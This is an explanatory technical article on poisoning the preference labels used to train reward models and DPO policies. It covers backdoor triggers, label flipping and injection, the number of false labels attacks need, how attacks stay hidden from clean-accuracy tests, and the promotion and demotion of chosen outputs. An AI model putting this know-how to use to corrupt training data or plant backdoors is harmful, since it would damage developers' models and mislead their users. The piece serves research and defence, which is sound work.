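# Poisoned preference labels and hidden errors in learned reward models

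## How rewards are learned from comparisons and where false labels enter

A reward model is a function that gives each outcome a score. Developers fit it to records of which of two outcomes somebody preferred, then use the scores to train a chatbot, steer a robot or rank products. Each record is called a preference label, and the person, account or program that supplies it is called an annotator. Because the model learns its scores from these labels, an annotator can deliberately submit false ones to introduce a chosen error into the scores.

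A company might pay people to write risky requests to a chatbot, read two replies and mark the safer one. An annotator could label honestly except when a request contains a certain pattern of characters, and then mark the more harmful reply as safer. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated this annotator by altering 212 of about 42,500 comparisons (0.5%) in a public dataset. The resulting reward model ordered 74.5% of ordinary test pairs correctly, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on the unaltered data, so a developer who ran only this test would not have noticed a problem. When the pattern was added to the test prompts, the first model's accuracy was 42.5% and the second's was 73.3%.

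### From one comparison to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one outcome to another equal the difference of their rewards. For outcomes A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. In practice it minimises the average, over all comparisons, of this loss:

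loss = −ln P(recorded winner preferred to recorded loser)

Suppose the model currently gives reply A a reward of 2.0 and reply B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. If the label names A as the winner, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If someone has flipped the label, the loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference determines how far training moves the scores. Its magnitude is 0.18 for the true label, which widens the difference, and 0.82 for the flipped label, which narrows it. At this point, one false label has about four and a half times as much effect on the scores as one true label, because it contradicts what the model has already learned.

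Honest labels on similar pairs counteract the false ones and outweigh them when there are enough honest labels. In the opening case, no honest annotator had used the pattern, so the false labels were the only evidence about prompts that contained it.

The probability that one outcome is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. This is why Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had to fix the zero point by convention. A false label can therefore make an outcome worse only relative to another outcome.

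The formula does not specify what kind of function produces the scores. A linear reward model multiplies each measured feature of an outcome by a weight and adds the results. A decision tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the features and assigns one score to all outcomes with the same test results. A boosted ensemble adds the scores of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. A neural reward model for text is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns its internal representation of the prompt and reply into a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

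### From the prompt to the trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took prompts from customers and from the annotators, a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons, so a single dishonest ranking could add dozens of false labels to the data.

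The researchers fitted a reward model to comparisons on some 33,000 prompts. They then let the policy, the language model in training, write replies to further prompts. The reward model scored each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely. In outline, the policy maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the price of drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour. No person labels anything in this last stage. An error in the reward model therefore applies to every reply of the affected kind, including replies to prompts that no annotator ever saw.

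Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats a reply's reward as β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that reply to the starting model's. It keeps the Bradley–Terry form of the loss but uses it to train the policy, so a false label affects the policy directly.

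RLHF is now one part of this training. Lambert places it in a sequence that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, where a checker supplies the reward. Developers still use preference labels for tone, helpfulness and much of what counts as harmful, which have no solutions to check answers against.

### What a wrong label can be for

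Many wrong labels are unintentional. Annotators tire, misread instructions or change their standards over the weeks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists culture, expertise and the design of the labelling screen as further causes of variation. To the extent that these mistakes are random, they partly cancel out. But if most annotators share a habit, such as liking long answers, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores.

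An attacker may try to make the reward model worse overall, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) call an untargeted attack in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. This aim is the hardest to hide because success visibly lowers the model's accuracy.

Promotion and demotion are narrower attacks that cause targeted reward errors, meaning wrong scores for what the attacker chose, with the rest of the model left nearly unchanged. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines promotion as raising the probability that a chosen outcome scores at least as high as one drawn at random from those it will compete with, and demotion as lowering that probability. A seller might promote its own product or demote a rival's, and someone hostile to vaccines might demote replies that contain vaccine information. The target can also be a whole class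 of outcomes. For example, *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes label flips that teach a reward model to score longer answers higher.

A backdoor is a hidden error that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The opening case is an example. Backdoors are harder to find by testing than promotion is, because a promoted product has the wrong score every time a tester checks it, while a model with a backdoor gives correct scores until the tester happens to include the trigger.

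### Who can change what

The literature distinguishes two ways of getting false labels into a dataset. A label flip reverses the label on an existing comparison, while injection adds new comparisons whose content the attacker chose. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats flipping as more constrained because the attacker can only use pairs already in the dataset. In practice, a person's access often falls between the two, depending on whether they control the prompt, the replies, the label or some combination of these.

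Paid annotators always control the label, and sometimes the prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project behind the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. In that project, the same crowdworker wrote the message and chose between the two replies, which is enough control to plant a trigger. If one person had written the prompts and another had judged the replies, a lone annotator could have flipped labels but could not have chosen where the trigger appeared. It is also plausible for one person to supply 0.5% of the data. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the comparisons, an average of 4% each.

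With many fake accounts, an outsider has the same powers on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues also list hijacked accounts, malware that answers on a user's behalf, and bribes to regular annotators, and they note that money and effort limit each method. The poisoning budget represents this limit as the number or share of comparisons the attacker controls. Goldblum and colleagues review a precedent in recommendation systems, where fake users submit ratings to make the system promote a chosen item to real customers.

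Ordinary users can influence the training data wherever a company trains on their feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT as a reward signal. No attacker was involved, but OpenAI initially assessed that the votes, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal and made the model more flattering. Its offline tests had generally looked good. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user could plant false facts by choosing only the prompts and votes, while the model wrote the replies.

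The publisher of a preference dataset can write the prompt, both replies and the label, which is injection in the full sense. The injected data reaches every developer who downloads the file. Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would like to reuse public preference data instead of gathering new labels. The platform that collects the labels, or an employee with write access, can flip, inject and delete labels, and can also alter their provenance, the record of who supplied each label, when and by what route. Lambert reports that AI models are increasingly used for labelling. Whoever controls such a model's instructions can falsify labels as a human annotator could.

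### How to tell whether an attack worked, and whether it shows

Clean accuracy is the share of honestly labeled, trigger-free test comparisons that the reward model orders correctly. Accuracy with the trigger is the same share after the tester adds the trigger to the prompts but keeps the honest labels. The measure of attack success depends on the attacker's aim. For promotion, it is how often the target scores higher than its competitors, and for demotion, how often it scores lower. For a backdoor, it is how often the wrong reply scores higher when the trigger is present.

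In the opening case that last figure is 57.5%, but the honest model already misordered 26.7% of the same pairs, so the attack accounts for about 31 percentage points. A success rate given without the honest baseline overstates the effect of the false labels. It also matters whether the figure describes the reward model or the finished policy, because Rando and Tramèr needed about 5% of the data, ten times as much, before the policy gave harmful replies to the trigger.

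Clean accuracy is also the usual measure of how well an attack is hidden. Wu and colleagues count an attack as stealthy if clean accuracy does not fall much, and argue that even a drop of over 10% need not discredit the data, since people disagree anyway. That seems too lenient, because when Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose labels they had left out of training, accuracy fell only about three points, from 72.4% to 69.6%. A developer who knew this would have reason to investigate a drop of ten points. But a careful attacker causes no such drop. The backdoored model in the opening case lost no clean accuracy, and *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which studies injected comparisons, also reports that the attack was hard to detect from the reward model's evaluation scores.

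### Why a false preference looks like an honest one

Checking labels one by one is difficult because honest people often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and the company's researchers. At that rate, a researcher who rechecked all 42,500 comparisons in the opening case would dispute nearly 16,000. Even if all 212 false labels were among those, they would make up about one in 75 of the disputed labels.

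Some of this disagreement is error. Workers labeling Bai and colleagues' safety data were told to pick the *more* harmful reply, so one who misread the instruction would have produced the same record as a saboteur. Much of the disagreement has other causes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording and real differences in values, so a developer who deletes minority answers as suspicious may remove views that some workers actually hold.

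An annotator's consistency over time is only a partial guide to whether their labels can be trusted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without holding any stable opinion, and that repeating questions can reveal this. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so such a filter alters what the reward model learns even when nobody is attacking. The paper also notes that a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes a consistency test, though their labels measure something other than what the developer intended. An annotator who lies by a fixed rule would also pass, because their answers would be consistent.

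Discussing comparisons improves agreement more than combining several annotators' answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%. Few projects would have time to discuss every pair, and 100 pairs drawn at random from the opening dataset would, more often than not, include none of the 212.

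## How many false labels a reward error needs, in theory

The 212 false labels in Rando and Tramèr's experiment were 0.5% of the dataset, and the attack's success may have depended on either the number or the percentage. If it depended on the percentage, an attacker facing ten times as much honest data would have needed about 2,120 false labels, and a developer could gain some protection by collecting more comparisons. If it depended on the number, 212 would still have been enough with the extra data. For models simple enough to analyse exactly, which one matters depends mainly on whether the honest data include comparisons that contradict the error, and on how the developer penalises large weights.

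### What one flip does

Training a linear reward model means looking for the feature weights with the lowest loss, which this derivation sums over all comparisons. At those weights, the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight) is zero.

Take a comparison between replies A and B. Let d be the features of A minus the features of B, and let p be the model's current probability that A wins. A label naming A contributes −(1 − p)d to the gradient, and a label naming B contributes pd. Flipping the label from A to B therefore changes the gradient by

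pd + (1 − p)d = d

and p drops out. The slopes of 0.18 and 0.82 in the earlier example add up to 1 for the same reason, and would do so whatever rewards the model had assigned. A flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at the start of training, at the end, and at any weights an attacker might want the model to have.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves the matching result for DPO with a log-linear policy. In such a policy, the log of a reply's probability is a weighted sum of the reply's features plus a constant shared by all replies to the same prompt. DPO multiplies the difference between replies by β, so the shift is βd.

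This turns the attack into a problem of addition. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at certain weights, θ†, where the honest labels produce a gradient g†. Training on the flipped dataset will settle at θ† only if the shifts from the flipped comparisons add up to −g†, which cancels that gradient. The attacker has to find such a set among the existing comparisons, using each at most once. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Some defences that trim suspicious comparisons use the same identity.

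### The smallest number of flips

The paper assumes that every reply's feature vector has length at most 1. Two such vectors differ by at most 2, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β and K flips shift it by at most 2βK. To cancel g†, the attacker therefore needs

K ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

where ‖g†‖ is the length, or norm, of the target gradient. If the norm is 4 and β is 0.1, each flip removes at most 0.2 and the attacker needs at least 20 flips. An attacker who can tolerate a leftover gradient of length 1 has to cancel only 3, which takes at least 15.

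A smaller β raises this minimum number of flips if g† stays the same. But β also scales the honest comparisons' share of g†, so dividing β by ten does not in general multiply the minimum by ten. Dataset size also affects the minimum through g†. Both grow with the dataset if each new honest comparison opposes the target, and neither changes if the new comparisons have no bearing on it.

Twenty flips would be enough only if every shift had the greatest possible length and they all pointed the same way. Real comparisons differ in many directions, and the paper gives two conditions that take this into account. Either one is enough to guarantee that no K flips can bring the gradient at the target within ε of zero:

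‖g†‖ − ε > √K × ‖V‖

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

Here V is the matrix whose columns are the shifts of all available comparisons, and ‖V‖ is the greatest length V can give to a vector of length 1. B is the length of the longest shift. The overlap μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts, so it is 1 if two of them lie along the same line and 0 if all are at right angles to each other.

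For the target above, with B = 0.2 and ε = 0, the second condition excludes attacks with up to 19 flips when μ is 1, the same as the simple bound, and up to 399 when μ is 0. The researchers measured an overlap μ of 0.807 in a random sample of 401 real comparisons, at which the condition would exclude up to 22 flips. In a sample they had picked for variety, μ was 0.263, and the condition would exclude up to 37. A single pair of near-duplicate comparisons pushes μ close to 1, so the condition may add little to the simple bound in a large dataset.

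A developer could use these conditions as a certificate, but only for one target set of weights at a time. An attacker who wants a product to outrank its rival would accept many sets of weights, and the developer would have to rule out the one that needs the fewest false labels. Failing both conditions does not show that an attack exists.

### The test on real comparisons

The researchers tried their methods on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of preferences between replies. They trained a log-linear DPO policy on 20,000 comparisons, with β = 1 and features from a small, fixed language model. They then took a subset of the comparisons, flipped some at random, added up the resulting shifts and used the total as the attacker's target. This guaranteed that a successful attack existed, with 7 flips among 50 comparisons in one setting and 10 among 401 in another. The experiment tested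 whether two search methods could recover the hidden set of flips.

In a case with 50 comparisons, both methods recovered all seven flips. Retraining on the flipped labels produced a policy whose probabilities differed from those of the honestly trained policy by a total of 0.224. The effect is real, but it took flipping 14% of the labels. The test doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need to make a policy favour a harmful reply if they started with only that goal, rather than a known set of flips.

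The largest shift in the 50-comparison setting was 3.47, above the theory's cap of 2β (here, 2), because the features were longer than the theory allows. Dividing by 2β would have overstated the minimum number of flips by about 70%, so a defender who applies the bound should measure the largest shift first. The researchers also found that the retrained policy changed little when their methods picked many of the wrong comparisons. Different sets of flips can produce similar policies, at least on subsets this small, which would make it hard to work back from a policy to the labels that corrupted it.

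### A backdoor worked through

Suppose a linear reward model scores a good reply to a risky request 3 points above a bad one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would then prefer the good reply about 95% of the time. An attacker wants the bad reply to score higher whenever the prompt contains a trigger that appears in no honest comparison.

The attack requires a feature that equals 1 for a bad reply to a prompt with the trigger and 0 otherwise. A feature that recorded only the presence of the trigger would cancel when the two replies are compared, because they share the prompt. If the required feature has weight w, the bad reply's lead over the good one is w − 3 when the trigger is present.

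Developers usually add a penalty on large weights to stop a model from fitting noise. Let it be λw²/2, where λ sets its strength. Honest comparisons have no effect on w, so the penalty keeps it at zero until somebody adds false labels. The attacker injects m comparisons that contain the trigger and name the bad reply as the winner. Training settles where their upward push on w equals the downward push of the penalty:

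m / (1 + e^(w − 3)) = λw

The two replies tie when w = 3. The left side of the equation is then m/2 and the right side is 3λ, so m = 6λ. With λ = 1, six false labels produce a tie and a seventh reverses the preference. With λ = 10, a tie requires 60 false labels. The number of honest comparisons does not appear in the equation, so the attacker needs the same number of false labels whether there are a thousand honest comparisons or a million.

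A more confident reversal takes many more false labels. Giving the bad reply a lead of 1, or a 73% chance of winning, takes about 15λ false labels, and a lead of 2, or an 88% chance, takes about 42λ. As the model comes to fit the false labels, each one has less effect on it, while the penalty keeps growing.

The calculation holds the honest margin fixed at 3. In a full fit, the false labels would also shift the weights behind that margin slightly in the attacker's favour, so 6λ slightly overestimates the number needed. An attacker who could only flip labels could not plant this backdoor, because no existing comparison contains the trigger and so no flip would change w. The attacker would have to inject comparisons, or at least control some of the prompts.

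### When to count and when to take a percentage

Many training programs minimise the average loss per comparison rather than the sum. This divides each label's push by N, the total number of comparisons, so the condition for a tie becomes m/(2N) = 3λ, or m = 6λN. With λ = 0.001, the attacker needs 240 false labels in a dataset of 40,000 comparisons and 2,400 in a dataset of 400,000, which is 0.6% in both cases.

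The evidence about the trigger is the same as before, but the penalty has changed, because a fixed λ in an averaged loss has the same effect as a λ in a summed loss that grows in proportion to the dataset. A developer might reasonably lower λ as data accumulate, because a larger dataset needs less protection against noise, but this would unintentionally make the number of false labels needed a fixed count again.

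The other thing that can turn a count into a percentage is honest evidence. Suppose, with the summed loss, that h honest comparisons contain the trigger and all name the good reply. A tie now takes

m = h + 6λ

injected labels, one more for each honest label. Flips are twice as effective, since each removes an honest label and adds a false one, so h/2 + 3λ of them would do if there are enough comparisons to flip. If the pattern occurs in one honest comparison in a thousand, h rises from 40 to 400 as the dataset grows from 40,000 to 400,000, and for a modest λ the attacker's budget rises almost in step.

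So a count is the right measure when more honest data would not affect the error and the penalty does not grow with the dataset, as with a backdoor that has a rare trigger. A percentage is the right measure when honest comparisons contradict the error at a steady rate, as they would if someone tried to make the model prefer long answers everywhere, or when the developer fixes λ in an averaged loss.

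Language models are usually trained on their fine-tuning data for only a few passes, and training stops well before it reaches any exact balance. The error can still depend on the number of false labels rather than their share of the data. If the model in the example updates w after every comparison with a step size of 0.05 and no penalty, about 79 false labels raise w from 0 to 3, however many honest comparisons lie between them.

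### The evidence from pretraining

The best-known evidence for a fixed count comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

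The same researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. This fits the worked example, because the added data were ordinary instructions without the trigger, which did not contradict the backdoor.

The linear example does not fit the experiments perfectly. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. In the linear example, clean data without the trigger would leave w unchanged, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so later training can overwrite the effects of earlier training. They also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each training batch contained more of them. They suggest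 this is because the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data.

None of these experiments used preference labels. A poisoned document shows the model exactly what to produce, while a false preference label only ranks one reply above another, and in RLHF the error must then pass from the reward model to the policy. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoned fine-tuning, including those on preference data, often reported the percentage of poisoned data without testing how attack success changed with the mix of clean and poisoned data. The poisoning budgets measured for neural reward models therefore don't show whether the number of false labels or their percentage matters.

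In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) looked for a theoretical explanation of the near-constant count. They analysed a small classifier whose honest data vary at random along the trigger's direction, so honest examples do restrain the trigger's weight. If the classifier is linear, success depends on the poisoned fraction multiplied by the square of the trigger's strength. An attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 must therefore make the trigger ten times as strong to compensate. The same square appears in the worked example, where a trigger feature of size s instead of 1 would need 6λ/s² false labels.

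If the classifier can also learn a feature of its own, the fourth power of the trigger's strength replaces the square, and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. The researchers saw the same advantage for the attacker when they trained neural networks on images. In both versions of the theory, clean accuracy changes at most in proportion to the square of the poisoned fraction, so a small attack barely affects it.

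This explains part of what Souly and colleagues found. The poisoned fraction fell by a factor of about 22 between their smallest and largest models. To compensate, the trigger would have needed to be 4.7 times as strong under the linear formula, or about 2.2 times as strong under the feature-learning formula, but the researchers did not strengthen it.

### Imposing a whole policy

An attacker who wants to dictate a policy's behaviour on ordinary prompts has to overcome the honest comparisons about those prompts, whereas a backdoor changes the model where honest data are missing. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many injected comparisons would be enough to overcome the honest ones. They assume that the attacker knows the honest dataset, the training method and the starting policy, and can construct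 a pair of replies with any desired difference in features.

For RLHF with linear rewards, where each task is a single reply, a sufficient number is

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖) / 0.278

rounded up, where n is the number of honest comparisons and ω† is a set of reward weights that leads to the attacker's policy. The constant 0.278 is the most that one injected comparison can contribute in the direction of the target once the model has reached it. If λ and the length of ω† are both 1, an attacker facing 10,000 honest comparisons is certain to succeed with about 72,000 injected ones, and the figure grows tenfold when the honest dataset does.

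The attacker needs at most seven false comparisons for every honest one, and probably far fewer. The term 2n‖ω†‖ covers the worst case, in which every honest comparison opposes the target as strongly as possible. If honest training would already produce the attacker's policy, the attacker needs no false comparisons.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this work as showing that the number of comparisons an attacker needs to inject grows linearly with the dataset. The theorems show only that such a number is sufficient. Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum for DPO, but its formula subtracts n, so the minimum falls as the dataset grows and eventually drops below zero, where it rules nothing out. Their conclusion that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF relies on this minimum, so it applies only when the target is far from the starting policy or the honest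 dataset is small. The worked example still gives a reason to expect the number needed to grow with the dataset when honest comparisons contradict the target, because each honest label on the disputed point had to be matched by a false one.

### Getting the same error from fewer flips

An attack may also use more flips than it needs. A flip shifts a linear model's gradient by the difference in features between the paired responses, so one flip on a pair that differs by 2 in some feature can shift the gradient as much as two flips on pairs that differ by 1. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) used this redundancy to work out the fewest flips an annotator who controls only the labels would need to reproduce an existing attack's effect.

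The researchers treated each label as a probability that the attacker can raise or lower. The attacker then looks for the smallest total change that has the same combined effect on the weights as the original attack. This problem is convex, so standard software finds the minimum, and the researchers derived lower and upper bounds on it. The reduction from the original attack is largest when there are many more comparisons than features, because many different sets of flips then lead to the same weights. On artificial data, the reduction appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

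The reductions were smaller on real data. Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make language models write longer answers, using three models with 3,072 to 5,120 features. The method removed 8% to 13% of the flips on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and 20% to 30% on one of 160,800, which at best left about 5,600 flips instead of 8,000. It removed none on a dataset with fewer training comparisons than features.

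The attack with fewer flipped labels was also weaker in some cases. For the model with the largest reduction in flips, the original set had made answers 55% longer on average, and the reduced set made them 27% longer. Rounding the ideal probabilities to actual labels loses some of the effect. The researchers also trained the whole model, whereas the theory holds its features fixed, and this may have weakened the effect further.

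Kusaka and colleagues also prove that richer features never reduce the number of label flips needed to reach a given target, and suggest that models with more features are more robust to such flips. Their theory assumes that the comparisons in the dataset determine the reward function everywhere, up to a constant for each prompt. A trigger that no comparison contains violates that assumption, so their result doesn't contradict the backdoor example, in which the attacker needed an extra feature. Extra features may therefore make it harder to shift the scores of ordinary replies while giving attackers more opportunities to create backdoors.

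### What depends on linearity and convexity

Flipping a label shifts the gradient by a constant only if the reward is linear or the policy is log-linear. In a neural reward model, the shift is the difference between the gradients of the two replies' rewards, which changes as the model learns. An attacker can calculate the shifts for one chosen set of weights, but they will be wrong for other weights.

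If flipped labels cancel the loss gradient at the attacker's target weights, training a log-linear policy ends at those weights, because its penalised loss is convex and has a single minimum. If the curvature of the loss is at least c everywhere, a leftover gradient of length ε at the target means that training ends within ε/c of it. A neural network's loss can have many minima and flat regions, so cancelling the gradient at the target weights only makes them a possible stopping point, and training may end elsewhere.

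The lower bound holds more broadly than the guarantee. Once training has fully converged, the gradient is zero, so the shifts must cancel the honest gradient at the final weights. The number of flips must then be at least ‖g†‖ divided by the largest shift, even if the model is nonlinear or the loss is nonconvex. But the cap of 2β no longer applies, and developers usually stop training a neural network before its gradient reaches zero.

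Nika and colleagues' formulas all assume linear rewards and log-linear policies, and they say it is unclear whether their attacks are feasible in more general models. Kusaka and colleagues can still calculate a minimum number of false labels when training can change the features as well as the weights, but that number only makes the target one possible outcome of training. They also call their worst case too conservative to expect in practice.

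The flip identity for reward models covers only the first of RLHF's two training stages. The effect on the policy also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Neither the identity nor the lower bound predicts the tenfold increase in false labels that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt the policy as well.

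## Raising or lowering the score of a chosen outcome

A trigger doesn't help a seller who wants a poor product to outrank better ones, because customers will see the product in ordinary searches. The false labels have to outweigh the honest comparisons that involve the product and similar products. Wu and colleagues measured how many label flips this takes in four kinds of data.

The researchers chose difficult targets, trying to promote the outcome that an honestly trained model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest. The success rate for promotion therefore starts near zero, and a rate of 50% means that the worst outcome has risen to about the middle of the ranking. The lowest-scoring outcome may not always be the hardest to promote, though. In a linear model, outcomes with extreme scores tend to have extreme features, so a given change in the weights shifts their scores more.

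### Estimating a label's effect, or looking for resemblance

Wu and colleagues tested two methods. One estimates the effect of changing each label. Changing a label changes the weights at which training settles, and the new weights change the target's score relative to the average of the others. The attacker can approximate this effect with calculus instead of retraining the model once for every label. But the approximation requires a table of the loss's curvature with a row and a column for every weight, which would have about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers didn't try this method on their language model. On image data, one of the shortcuts they tested took about 12 hours for a single attack.

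The other idea is to promote the target by flipping comparisons that similar outcomes lost, or to demote it by flipping comparisons that they won. This works because reward models generalise. A flip moves a linear model's weights towards the features of the false winner, which also raises the scores of other outcomes that share those features. The attacker needs to know very little about the model, and an annotator could choose the comparisons by eye. Wu and colleagues find this simplicity particularly concerning because annotators are among the likely attackers.

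Estimating effects worked best for promotion in simulated robot control, while resemblance did about as well on video games and clearly better on product reviews when the reward model was a neural network. A developer who tests a reward model against only one attack could underestimate the risk. The attackers also didn't need full information. In the robot data, estimates made with a network of a different size worked about as well as those made with the real one, and success fell only slowly when the attacker knew just part of the dataset.

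An attacker can try out a target only against outcomes that are already in the dataset. Wu and colleagues prove that the best attack on a sample of outcomes is also nearly the best attack on new outcomes from the same source, if the sample has at least this many:

(64/ε²) × (2(d + 1) ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

Here ε is the tolerated error in the success rate, γ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and d is the dimension of the family of reward functions, which for a linear model is the number of features. With 20 features, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 1.3 million outcomes. None of the datasets contained nearly that many, so the evidence that these attacks work comes from the experiments.

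### Results in four kinds of data

The language data came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset of 30,000 pairs of answers labeled by which answer is less harmful. The reward model was a version of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. For robot control, the researchers generated random movements in the MuJoCo physics simulator and used the simulator's reward to set the unpoisoned labels. They did the same with screen images from three Atari games. For recommendations, they paired Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and labeled the one with the higher rating as the winner.

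The table gives results for promotion. The numbers of flips assume that the researchers trained on all the comparisons listed.

| Data and reward model | Comparisons | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety, neural | 30,000 | 0.3% (90) | 100% |
| MuJoCo Hopper, neural | 1,250 | 5% (about 63) | over 60% |
| MuJoCo Hopper, neural | 1,250 | 10% (125) | about 90% |
| MuJoCo Reacher and Walker2D, neural | 1,250 each | 10% (125) | just over 50% |
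| Amazon reviews, neural | 4,500 | 1% (45) | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural | 4,500 | 5% (225) | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear | 4,500 | 10% (450) | 100% |

In the Atari games, the best attack reached nearly 50% success with 5% of labels flipped. In the robot data, demoting an outcome was often easier than promoting one. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, flipping 1% of the labels (at most 13) demoted the best movement with nearly 100% success.

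The language data seem far more vulnerable than the other datasets when the budget is measured as a percentage of labels, but the difference is smaller when it is measured as a number of flips. The attack on the language data used 90 flips. Moving an Amazon review most of the way up its ranking took half as many, and moving one to the top took more than twice as many. The percentage for the language data is so small partly because that dataset is nearly seven times as large as the Amazon one.

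The language result also rests on a single run because training was expensive, and another run might need more or fewer flips. The researchers repeated every other experiment five times. A weakness of the other datasets is that their honest labels come from a simulator, a game or a rating, so they lack most of the disagreement found when people compare two answers directly.

Clean accuracy fell very little in the language and Amazon experiments, and only slightly in the robot data at budgets of up to 5%. Small drops are expected when the error is narrow. If the target and outcomes like it appear in 0.3% of test comparisons, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses at most 0.3 percentage points. A developer would have to test the target itself, or something close to it, to notice the change.

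### Why so few flips were enough in the language data

Wu and colleagues attribute the language result to repetition. The dataset covers a limited set of prompts and answers, so many comparisons contain identical or nearly identical answers. An attacker who wants to promote one answer can flip the labels on comparisons that its near-copies lost, and the reward model will treat the answer and its near-copies alike.

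Suppose 100 near-copies of the target have each lost one comparison against answers of similar quality to one another. If the attacker flips k of those labels, the near-copies win k comparisons and lose 100 − k. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their lead over the rivals becomes

ln(k / (100 − k))

Flipping 50 labels brings them level, and flipping 90 gives them a lead of 2.2, or a 90% chance of winning. The other 29,900 comparisons have little effect, so the number of flips an attacker needs depends on the number of near-copies and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

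The example also shows a problem with the explanation. Near-copies let each flip have its full effect on the target, but each near-copy also adds an honest label that the attacker has to overcome. With 1,000 near-copies, the attacker would need 500 flips just to match the remaining honest labels. Wu and colleagues suggest that flipping any subset of the relevant labels is highly effective, but in the example a subset smaller than 50 would not be. They did not vary the amount of repetition. Repeating the attack without the near-copies would test the explanation directly.

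If the explanation is right, the weakness lies more in the dataset than in language models, and a developer can check for it before training by counting how often similar answers recur. This check would be useful because the defences Wu and colleagues tried barely affected the language attack.

One person could also easily supply ninety labels. Wu and colleagues note that 70 annotators produced the larger dataset of about 330,000 pairs from the same project. Each supplied 1.4% of the labels on average, so 0.3% is about a fifth of one annotator's share. However, a dishonest annotator would need to receive the comparisons that resemble the target, which is unlikely if the developer assigns work at random and the target has few near-copies.

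### A linear model against a neural one

Wu and colleagues attacked two kinds of reward model on only one dataset, the Amazon reviews. One model was linear and the other was a three-layer neural network. Both used the same features, which an older language model called BERT had extracted from the text. To reach 100% success, the attacker had to flip 10% of the labels for the linear model and 5% for the network.

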